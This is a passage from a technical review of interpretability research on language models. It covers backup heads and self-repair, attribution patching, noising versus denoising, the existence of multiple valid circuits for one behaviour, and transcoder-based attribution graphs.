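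Backup heads can be identified in the intact model more accurately than the 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. Like conditional co-ablation, this ranking needs a list of name movers, which the attribution methods did not have.

Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, although chance would give fewer than one. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984 and put almost six backups in the top eight. This fits the concern about squared effects, but Gong and colleagues kept subtraction because division is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

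The four other heads in the top eight could be undocumented backups or mistakes. To test whether the whole group contributed to the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their intact outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The top eight therefore did contribute, but they were not equivalent to the documented backups. When the researchers removed either group along with the name movers, the resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average. Replacing the documented backups with random heads gave a difference of 1.24, which is not much larger.

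Finding the backups depended on which heads were removed, not only on how much damage the removal did. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. With these sets as S, the average AUC was 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

The list of primary heads can be incomplete. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full list reduced it to 0.74. The researcher therefore has to know at least some of the primary heads already. Direct contributions can identify them near the output, as they did in Chinchilla. Earlier in the network, two heads that compensate for each other might have neither a direct contribution nor an effect when ablated alone, so the researcher would have no reason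 to list either. Trying every head in turn as the primary one would mean testing all 13.1 million pairs again.

### Results on other models

Only GPT-2 small had a documented set of backups to recover, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight other models, of 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as S and chose ten more heads to remove with them. They then compared the resulting damage to copying with the damage from removing the same four heads plus ten random ones.

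Removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in all eight models. Averaged across model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage, slightly less than the 6.86 times for AtP*. Qwen2.5-7B raised both averages, with a ratio of about 22 for each method. Without it, the average for conditional co-ablation was 3.55. In three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads ranked highest by single-head ablation did more damage than removing those chosen by conditional co-ablation.

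The method therefore did not keep its clear lead from GPT-2 small in these tests. The tests are also a weaker check on backups, because removing a head can do damage even if the head is not a backup.

Gong and colleagues tested the scores more directly by comparing them with the amount of repair each head carried out, which they measured by freezing the head. They used four kinds of primary head and three sets of prompts for each. The scores and the measured repair were positively related in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, which is too weak to trust a head's exact place in the ranking.

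### Gradient estimates and self-repair

Testing units one at a time can be too expensive even without combinations. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation on another prompt − activation on this prompt) · gradient

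The estimate extrapolates from the output's response to a very small change, assuming that the response grows in proportion to the size of the change. This assumption is often wrong. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) corrected two errors that make important units look unimportant, and named the improved method AtP*.

The first error arises when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. A small change to its query or key then has almost no effect, although a large change could redirect the head completely. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

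The second error involves self-repair. Ablating head A has a direct effect of −2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.4 through head B, for a total of −0.6. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 40%, the estimate for that effect is +1.96 and the estimated total is −0.04, so A appears to have almost no effect.

To prevent this, AtP* repeats the estimate once for each of the model's *L* layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then combines the absolute values:

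adjusted estimate = (sum of |estimate with one layer blocked|) / (*L* − 1)

Blocking B's layer removes the repair and gives an estimate of −2.0 for A. If no other layer responds to A, a 12-layer model has an adjusted estimate of 0.22, well above 0.04. But B's layer counts for less in a deeper model, and with 80 layers the adjusted estimate would be only 0.06.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. AtP* usually found the most important units with far fewer runs than direct testing would need. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to affect different units on different prompts.

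AtP* still aims to estimate the total effect of changing one unit, so a perfect estimate for A would be 0.6, not 2.0. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this target can miss a unit when later components make up for its loss. They also offer a check that changes random sets of the remaining units to put an upper bound on the effect of any unit AtP* missed. The check assumes that the effect of changing a set is roughly the sum of its units' individual effects, which is not true of a head and its backups.

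More accurate gradients would not solve this problem. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a way to flag unreliable estimates and correct only those, using information about how the gradient changes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so measuring a few components exactly can greatly reduce the error. Both approaches bring the estimate closer to the true single-unit effect, but that effect is small when a backup takes over.

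Gradients are much more useful for finding backups when researchers compare a model's intact and ablated states. Gong and colleagues calculated AtP* scores before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the difference. This raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.938, almost matching conditional co-ablation. In a model like Chinchilla, this method would replace thousands of ablations in each state with about 80 forward and backward passes, although nobody has shown that the estimates stay accurate at that size.

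### Adding information instead of removing it

Researchers also call resample ablation noising when the replacement comes from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. Denoising does the opposite, starting with the corrupted prompt and restoring one head's normal output. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two can identify different heads:

| How heads A and B combine | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
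|---|---|---|
| In parallel, where either is enough | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| In series, where both are necessary | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |

Noising tests whether a head is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. A pair of backups is roughly a parallel circuit, so denoising is the better way to find such pairs.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measurements differ by an interaction term:

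effect of noising = effect of denoising + interaction

The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the normal or the corrupted prompt. Denoising head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the main name movers, raised the margin by 2.58, more than denoising any other head. Noising it lowered the margin by only 0.29, ranking 12th. The interaction was −2.28.

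Noising and denoising each missed a different part of the circuit. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th with denoising, but between 15th and 128th with noising. Noising put all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising left out all but one. These nine heads help later heads find the right name, so restoring one of them achieves little while the others are still processing the wrong prompt.

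The two rankings also agreed less in some larger models. On indirect object identification, their rank correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The correlation also depends on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction shrinks as the two prompts' activations become more alike.

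A negative interaction does not show which head backs up which. Three of the four backups that behave like name movers had almost the same effect with or without the main name movers. Head 2 in layer 10 had a very small interaction of −0.07, and only removing heads together revealed that its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers.

Removing more heads can do less damage. Noising the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the margin when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit was noised. A joint ablation therefore needs a specific purpose, such as testing whether one group of heads replaces another.

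Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combined noising and denoising to sort the connections in a circuit. They classed a connection as serial if only noising found it, parallel if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. Additive connections each make their own contribution. The two searches have to keep about the same number of connections, or the method will misclassify some.

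On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by noising alone. Removing the combined circuits did more damage, which suggests that they included more of the backups. In the indirect object circuit, the parallel connections almost always came from heads with the same function, as we would expect if the heads were interchangeable. The combined method roughly doubles the computation needed for a search, but this is still much less than testing every set would take. Because the method still changes connections one at a time or estimates their effects, it may miss some backups.

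### Making an ablation result reliable

Mistakes in the experiment can also make a head look important or unimportant. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked an existing ablation program on GPT-2 small and found that it did not remove individual heads.

GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, which removed part of every head's contribution. The correct method zeroes the slice before the multiplication. The effects measured in the two ways had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Zeroing before the multiplication also isolates a single query head in models with grouped-query attention.

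The metric must also be able to change when heads are removed. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On a simple copying task it scored 99.5%, so its accuracy could fall, but the model could also lose confidence without a drop in accuracy. Accuracy similarly failed to show falls in the margin in the 1-billion-parameter models. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change on both tasks.

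Using the same examples to choose the heads with the largest effects and to measure those effects exaggerates them, because some heads rank highly by luck. Huang chose the top five heads using half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws from either control group matched the chosen five.

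Huang then tested whether the heads were specific to copying by comparing their effect on copying with their effect on addition. The difference was larger than for random heads, but not convincingly (*p* = 0.078), and the result was weaker in a larger repeat (*p* = 0.274). Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where a head may do general processing that many tasks need. The experiment showed that the heads affect copying, but not that they are specific to it. Huang tested only GPT-2 small and the smaller DistilGPT2, and used only zero ablation, so some of the measured effect may come from replacing the heads' outputs with unnatural values.

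These precautions mainly keep researchers from treating an unimportant head as important. They do not reveal an important head whose backup compensates when it is removed, because Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the results. Applying the same controls to sets of heads would take more computation. Huang could build 1,000 control groups from 144 single-head measurements, but removing a whole group at once requires a new run for every control group, because the heads' separate effects do not predict their combined effect.

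## When one behaviour has several valid circuits

The methods for finding backups start from a primary circuit and look for whatever replaces it. But a model may have several circuits that each produce the same answer. A search can then return any one of them, so two careful research teams could publish different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Two circuits that pass the same test

Suppose heads P and Q both detect the right answer, and the margin is 3.0 if at least one is working and 0 otherwise. One researcher proposes a circuit containing only P, and another proposes one containing only Q.

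| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit with only P | Circuit with only Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| P | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Q | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits are perfectly faithful because each reproduces the full margin on its own, but neither is complete. Removing P breaks the first circuit but has no effect on the full model, and the same is true of Q and the second circuit. A circuit with both heads would be complete, but a search for the smallest faithful circuit would discard one of them.

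### Forcing a search to find something else

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. Their circuits consist of connections, each of which carries one component's output to a later component's input. The model has about 32,500 of them. The search learns which connections to keep by minimising a sum of four terms:

loss = task error + λ₁ × circuit size + λ₂ × completeness penalty + λ₃ × overlap with earlier circuits

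The completeness penalty favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model performing at chance, which is a weaker requirement than the completeness in the table above. The last term, which is new, penalises reusing connections from circuits the search has already found.

On indirect object identification, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. Without the overlap penalty, the circuits found by two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5% on indirect object identification.

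Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no single circuit to find, but the numbers support a narrower claim. The two circuits share 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected from random sets of the same sizes. They differ much less in their components: of the heads and MLP layers in either circuit, 64.2% are in both. This is weak evidence that the circuits are similar, because each includes about 70% of all components, and chance alone would give an overlap of about 54%.

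Some of the variety among valid circuits also comes from lenient scoring rules. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the circuits only had to favour the right name. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair shared 34%.

### A small shared core

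After 20 searches with the overlap penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, when practically none would be expected to by chance. With only those 11, the model still favoured the right name more than 90% of the time, and with only three of them it did so 86.7% of the time. These three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, then to the output.

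That head is the copy-suppression head, which in the full model attends to the right name and lowers its score. In the three-connection circuit, it receives nothing to guide its attention, so it probably attends evenly to the whole sentence. It would then lower the score of every name in the sentence, and lower the wrong name's score most because that name occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which is not how the full model uses the head.

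Removing any one of the three connections from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, well below chance. Chen and colleagues take the first result to mean that no connection is indispensable, but the second shows that the model depends on them jointly. The second result is also hard to explain, because removing one connection from a chain should be enough to break it.

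When the researchers banned all three connections, no search found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They found circuits that worked without these connections only by splitting the prompts by word order and searching each half separately. But the right name is always mentioned first in one half and second in the other, so a circuit could answer correctly by copying the name in that position, without working out which name was repeated.

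Removing the first large circuit lowers accuracy to 46.2%, even though more than 90% of the second one's connections remain. This drop would be odd if the two circuits were independent routes like P and Q. The likeliest reason for it is that both circuits need some of the 96 connections in their shared core. The completeness penalty encourages this overlap because it rewards a circuit for including whatever the rest of the model cannot do without.

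### What the existence theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that circuits with little overlap should exist. It is a counting argument:

1. Treat each unit's effect on the outputs as a fixed list of numbers, one for each output on each prompt. A circuit's effect is the sum of its units' lists.
2. Divide the space of possible sums into small boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall in the same box, so their outputs nearly match.
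3. If a box holds enough circuits, they cannot all overlap heavily, so some pair in it must have little in common.
4. If both circuits' outputs are close enough to the full model's, they give the same answers as the full model.

For circuits with *s* of a model's *E* units, step 2 requires

C(*E*, *s*) > (⌈2*sB*/δ⌉ + 1)^*D*

where C(*E*, *s*) is the number of such circuits, *B* is the largest effect any unit has on any output, and *D* is the number of outputs times the number of prompts.

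The proof leaves out normalisation and assumes that units' effects simply add up, which self-repair violates. A bigger gap lies between steps 3 and 4, where Chen and colleagues assume that the circuits match the full model instead of deriving it. Counting shows only that two circuits match each other, and two useless circuits could share a box just as easily.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats heads and MLP layers as the units, which gives GPT-2 small 156 units and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. The right-hand side is at least 2^*D*, so the condition fails once there are 156 prompts, even with one output per prompt. Counting individual connections as the units would raise that limit. The theorem describes one way low-overlap circuits could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the searches.

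### Different connections, same computation

Two circuits with different connections may still carry out the same procedure. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

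In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency bands shared 36.6% of their connections on average, while circuits from repeated searches within one band shared only 38.5%. Most of the difference between the bands' circuits therefore came from rerunning the search with new examples rather than from specialisation.

The circuits also worked outside their own band. In the same model, they averaged 88% accuracy on the band used to find them and 86% on the others. However, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, while those found with more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

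These circuits also shared a common core. In every model above 70 million parameters, keeping only the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Previous-token heads were especially common in the part shared by all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, that part also included all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied.

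The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at the end of one prompt with its state from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This shows the bands share a format for the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it the same way, because by the later layers the state may already contain the copied word.

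Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in six models that used different components for the two rules. This makes the negative result for Pythia informative, though word frequency is a mild change and copying is a simple task.

Evaluating whole components instead of individual connections can hide this variety. In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all five conditions gained 85 percentage points of accuracy when researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component, not just the connections the search selected. Circuits described as lists of heads are usually evaluated with these extra connections too, so they can look more faithful and more stable than the selected connections are.

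Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are organised differently because the connections fall in different layers. Given the Pythia results, this difference is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. They would also need to show that the circuits respond differently to new prompts or to changes in their internal states.

### One circuit, two mechanisms

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat two mechanisms as one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the circuit for boxes scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92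 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so a researcher could not tell from its faithfulness that it combined two mechanisms.

A single task can have several valid circuits. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by using three names instead of two, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth.

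A one-way failure may only mean that one variant needs an extra step. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of different mechanisms. For those pairs, an algorithm grouped the prompts by which connections mattered on each one, and the groups mostly matched the two variants even though the algorithm wasn't told which variant each prompt came from. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

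### Consistent across prompts, or specific to a task

A circuit averaged over many prompts may not describe any single prompt's circuit well. Li and Subramani checked this by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of units. They then measured how much of each prompt's circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. With heads and MLP layers as units, the median was 88.6% with one scoring method and 78.4% with another. With the first method, units that appeared in all 1,000 circuits made up only 38.5% of a circuit on average.

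These consistent circuits were barely specific to their tasks, while neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's. The exception was indirect object identification, where removing the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. Consistency did not guarantee importance either. For a Boolean logic task, much the same heads and MLP layers recurred from prompt to prompt, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones.

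Li and Subramani also removed the parts of a task's circuit that another task's circuit lacked. For addition, this eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, it damaged performance on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

The choice of method changed the circuits more than the choice of task. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits of attention heads and MLP layers with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56. In the two Gemma models, that method's circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, so a researcher using it would hardly have noticed the attention heads.

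### Removing a circuit and searching again

If a model has a second, independent circuit for a task, researchers should be able to find it after deleting the first. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tried this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task about living and non-living things. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something like a storm. They scored each model by the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They used only the prompt pairs where the model favoured the correct kind of noun on both prompts, a little under half of the total.

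Researchers found circuits in four models, with a faithfulness of 0.86 to 0.92. They then removed either the whole circuit or just its 20 highest-scoring connections, and repeated the search on what was left. To remove a connection, they replaced its activations with those from the opposite prompt in each pair.

| Model | Best new circuit, whole circuit removed | Best new circuit, top 20 removed | Entire remaining model, top 20 removed |
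|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

All the figures are faithfulness scores close to zero. Removing 20 other high-ranking connections did far less damage, leaving faithfulness at 0.58 or higher. The near-zero scores are evidence against a compact second circuit that avoids the removed connections, or at least against one that this search could find on these prompts. They are also evidence against strong self-repair, because activations in the rest of the model could change after the removal, yet almost no faithfulness was recovered.

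The second search adds less than it seems to. After the top 20 connections were removed, the entire remaining model could barely do the task, so any part of it was unlikely to do much better. The search could have found a new circuit only if other components had been suppressing it.

The test also doesn't rule out several routes that begin in the same place. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important. If that connection carries "flooded" when the sentence contains "inspected", later layers receive much the same information as if the verb itself had changed, and all the alternative routes that depend on that layer would fail together. This may be why the result resembles the one in GPT-2 small. There, banning a three-connection core that starts with the same connection also stopped the search, even though many different circuits exist when the core is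 available. A better test for backups would leave the first MLP layer alone, remove only the later parts of the circuit, and search again.

Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might appear with other prompts or another scoring rule, or might be too large and diffuse for their search to find. Their transfer tests suggest that the models have more components for making this distinction than the circuits contain. With new sentences and with names as the possible answers, the full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, while the circuits were right 5% to 52% of the time.

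### Why training allows several circuits

Ordinary training does not reward a model for using few components. Suppose the margin *z* between two possible answers is the sum of contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on from different heads. The loss and its slope are:

loss = log(1 + e^(−*z*)), and ∂loss/∂*c*ᵢ = −1/(1 + e^*z*) for every head *i*

The loss depends only on the total contribution, so one head contributing 4.0 gives the same loss as four heads contributing 1.0 each. The slope is also the same for every head, so training increases the contributions of all the heads that can help at once. The slope shrinks from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4, so training then has little effect on heads that have not begun to help. This explains many small contributions better than it explains a dormant backup, though normalisation and interactions between layers complicate the picture in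 real models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues connect redundancy to the theoretical result that sets of weights with different internal mechanisms can reach the same loss. Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, is another reason for overlap. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks that use different features may still have to share a head or MLP layer.

There is little direct evidence about how a behaviour comes to have several valid circuits during training. Li and Subramani followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 through training and found that its circuits were most consistent across prompts within the first 32 billion tokens, then became less consistent. The decline could mean that the computation spread across more components, or that the model learned to treat different prompts differently. Ablation could not distinguish between these explanations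 because the model's accuracy was near chance for most of the run.

### What a circuit claim should state

When several circuits pass the same tests, it is misleading to call one of them "the circuit for indirect object identification". It is more accurate to describe it as a set of connections that is sufficient for a certain score on certain prompts when everything else is replaced in a certain way. The description should also specify whether the score is accuracy, the margin or a match with all of the model's probabilities, since more circuits pass under a looser score.

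Repeated searches show which parts of a circuit are stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. The runs should vary the prompts and, because methods disagree so much, the search method too. Punzo and colleagues got nearly identical circuits from three samples of prompts, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, but they used the same scoring method each time, so the agreement does not establish that the circuit is unique.

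A claim that a circuit is necessary needs separate evidence that removing it does more damage than removing random components or another task's circuit. For the first of the two large circuits in GPT-2 small, a defensible claim would be that its 1,158 connections are enough to favour the right name on these sentence templates when all others are set to zero, that removing them reduces the model to chance performance, and that a second circuit sharing only 96 of them does equally well.

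## Features as the unit of analysis

Circuits made of different heads can carry the same information, so some researchers track what heads write to the residual stream instead of which heads write it. Suppose ten heads each add 0.3 along the direction that stands for "the answer is Mary". A feature that reads this direction has an activation of 3.0, and any other set of contributions with the same total would give the same activation. Removing one head lowers the activation to 2.7, while zeroing the feature removes all ten contributions.

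This works only for heads that come before the point where the feature reads the stream. In the earlier example with heads A and B, a feature after both would register their combined 2.5, and zeroing it would do as much damage as removing both heads, so the researcher would not need to know that B is A's backup. A feature in a layer between them would register only A's 2.0, and B could make up for most of the loss if that feature were zeroed.

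### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so researchers train a separate network to find the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one of the model's activation vectors, *x*, and rebuilds it from a small number of active features:

feature activations: *z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

reconstruction: *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

training loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (penalty on active features)

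The function *f* sets weak activations to zero. Each row of *E* is a feature's encoder vector, the direction the feature reads, and each column of *D* is a feature's decoder vector, the direction it writes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that SAEs have become a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour.

A transcoder computes *z* in the same way, but *x* is the input to an MLP layer and the training target is that layer's output, *y*:

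training loss = ‖*y* − (*Dz* + *c*)‖² + λ × (penalty on active features)

An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder approximates what an MLP layer does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The paper's largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

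### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders to build an attribution graph for a single prompt in five steps:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** Transcoder features take the place of the MLP neurons in every layer.
2. **Add back the errors.** The researchers add whatever the transcoder misses on this prompt as fixed error terms, so the rebuilt model's output matches the original exactly.
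3. **Freeze attention and normalisation.** Every head keeps the attention weights it had on this prompt, and every normalisation step keeps its scale. Everything between two features is then linear.
4. **Compute the links.** The strength of a link is the amount that one feature adds to another's input.
5. **Prune.** Keeping only the most influential features typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%.

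Replacement models depend heavily on the error terms to match the original model. Without them, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the simplest formula for a link between two features at the same position, which is the source's activation times the match between what it writes and what the target reads. Adding the routes through single heads gives:

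link = *a* × [*d* · *e* + Σ αₕ (*M*ₕ*d*) · *e*]

Here *a* is the source feature's activation, *d* is its decoder vector and *e* is the target feature's encoder vector. For each head *h*, αₕ is the frozen attention weight from the target's position to the source's, and *M*ₕ is the head's copying map. If the features are at different positions, only the sum over heads applies. The full calculation also includes chains of several heads and the frozen normalisation scales.

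In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A feature for the word "Digital" helps activate a later feature for outputting a D. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "Digital" feature has an activation of 4.0 and ten heads each attend to it with a weight of 0.5. If the match (*M*ₕ*d*) · *e* is 0.1 for every head, each head contributes 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the link between the two features is their sum, 2.0. A single head with a weight of 1.0 and a match of 0.5 would give the same link. The graph would show a single line in either case, as it would for the link between "large" and "small" that ran through more than forty heads in ordinary GPT-2.

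The effect of ablating a feature can differ from its link to the target. Suppose the target receives 2.0 from the "Digital" feature and 0.6 from other sources, for a total of 2.6, and becomes active only above 1.0. Zeroing the "Digital" feature leaves 0.6, so the target switches off and its activation falls by 2.6, more than the link of 2.0.

### What the graph gains and hides

Attribution removes nothing from the model, so no backup reacts and self-repair cannot mask a contribution. Head A would count for its full 2.0, not the 0.6 that ablation measures. Direct contributions to the logits have the same advantage, but links also measure effects on features in the middle of the network, which could help find backups. Ahmad and colleagues point out that earlier self-repair studies measured compensation by its contribution to the logits, a measure that becomes less reliable further from the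 output. They argue that this is why those studies found compensating components only in late layers.

But a strong link does not show that the model needs the source feature, because another route might replace it. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too restrictive a test when several mechanisms work in parallel. A graph can correctly describe each mechanism, but it cannot show what would happen if one failed. A fully dormant backup has no links because it contributes nothing in the intact model, as we would expect from the earlier proof about such backups.

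Features that are inactive for other reasons are also missing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They suggest searching more generally for features that a single ablation would activate, which would be close to conditional co-ablation with features in place of heads.

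The researchers checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. But they kept attention patterns fixed during these interventions, so no head could respond by attending elsewhere, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do. In the case studies, they also usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These experiments can support a proposed mechanism, but they show little about self-repair.

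### Why heads attend where they do

Freezing attention leaves a larger gap in the explanation when the output depends mainly on where heads attend. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph links "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output, but it does not show why heads attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

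Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap. A head's attention score, before the scores are converted into weights, is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*v*ᵢᵀ *Q* *u*ⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Features at the attending position have activations *a*ᵢ and directions *v*ᵢ, and features at the position it may attend to have activations *b*ⱼ and directions *u*ⱼ. *Q* combines the head's query and key weights. Each term in the attention score is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers it.

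Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each link between features. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and traced only one layer at a time, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The drawback is that links through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

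On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other typical aunts' names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads.

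Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, an instance of the Hydra effect. They mention this only briefly and leave closer study for later, but it suggests that head redundancy affects a commercial model even when researchers choose their interventions by feature. It is also in tension with Rushing and Nanda's informal impression that induction heads do not undergo repair.

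The method also explained how the model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question. Heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active there, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads detected a match between the object and the colour, and another detected a mismatch. Amplifying the output of just one of these heads flipped the answer, although amplifying several had a stronger effect.

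These attributions explain attention scores better than they explain attention weights. A head's weights must add up to 1, so a position can lose weight because another position's score rose. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into contributions from interpretable parts, and measures how much of each score those parts leave unexplained.

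### Breaking attention layers into smaller units

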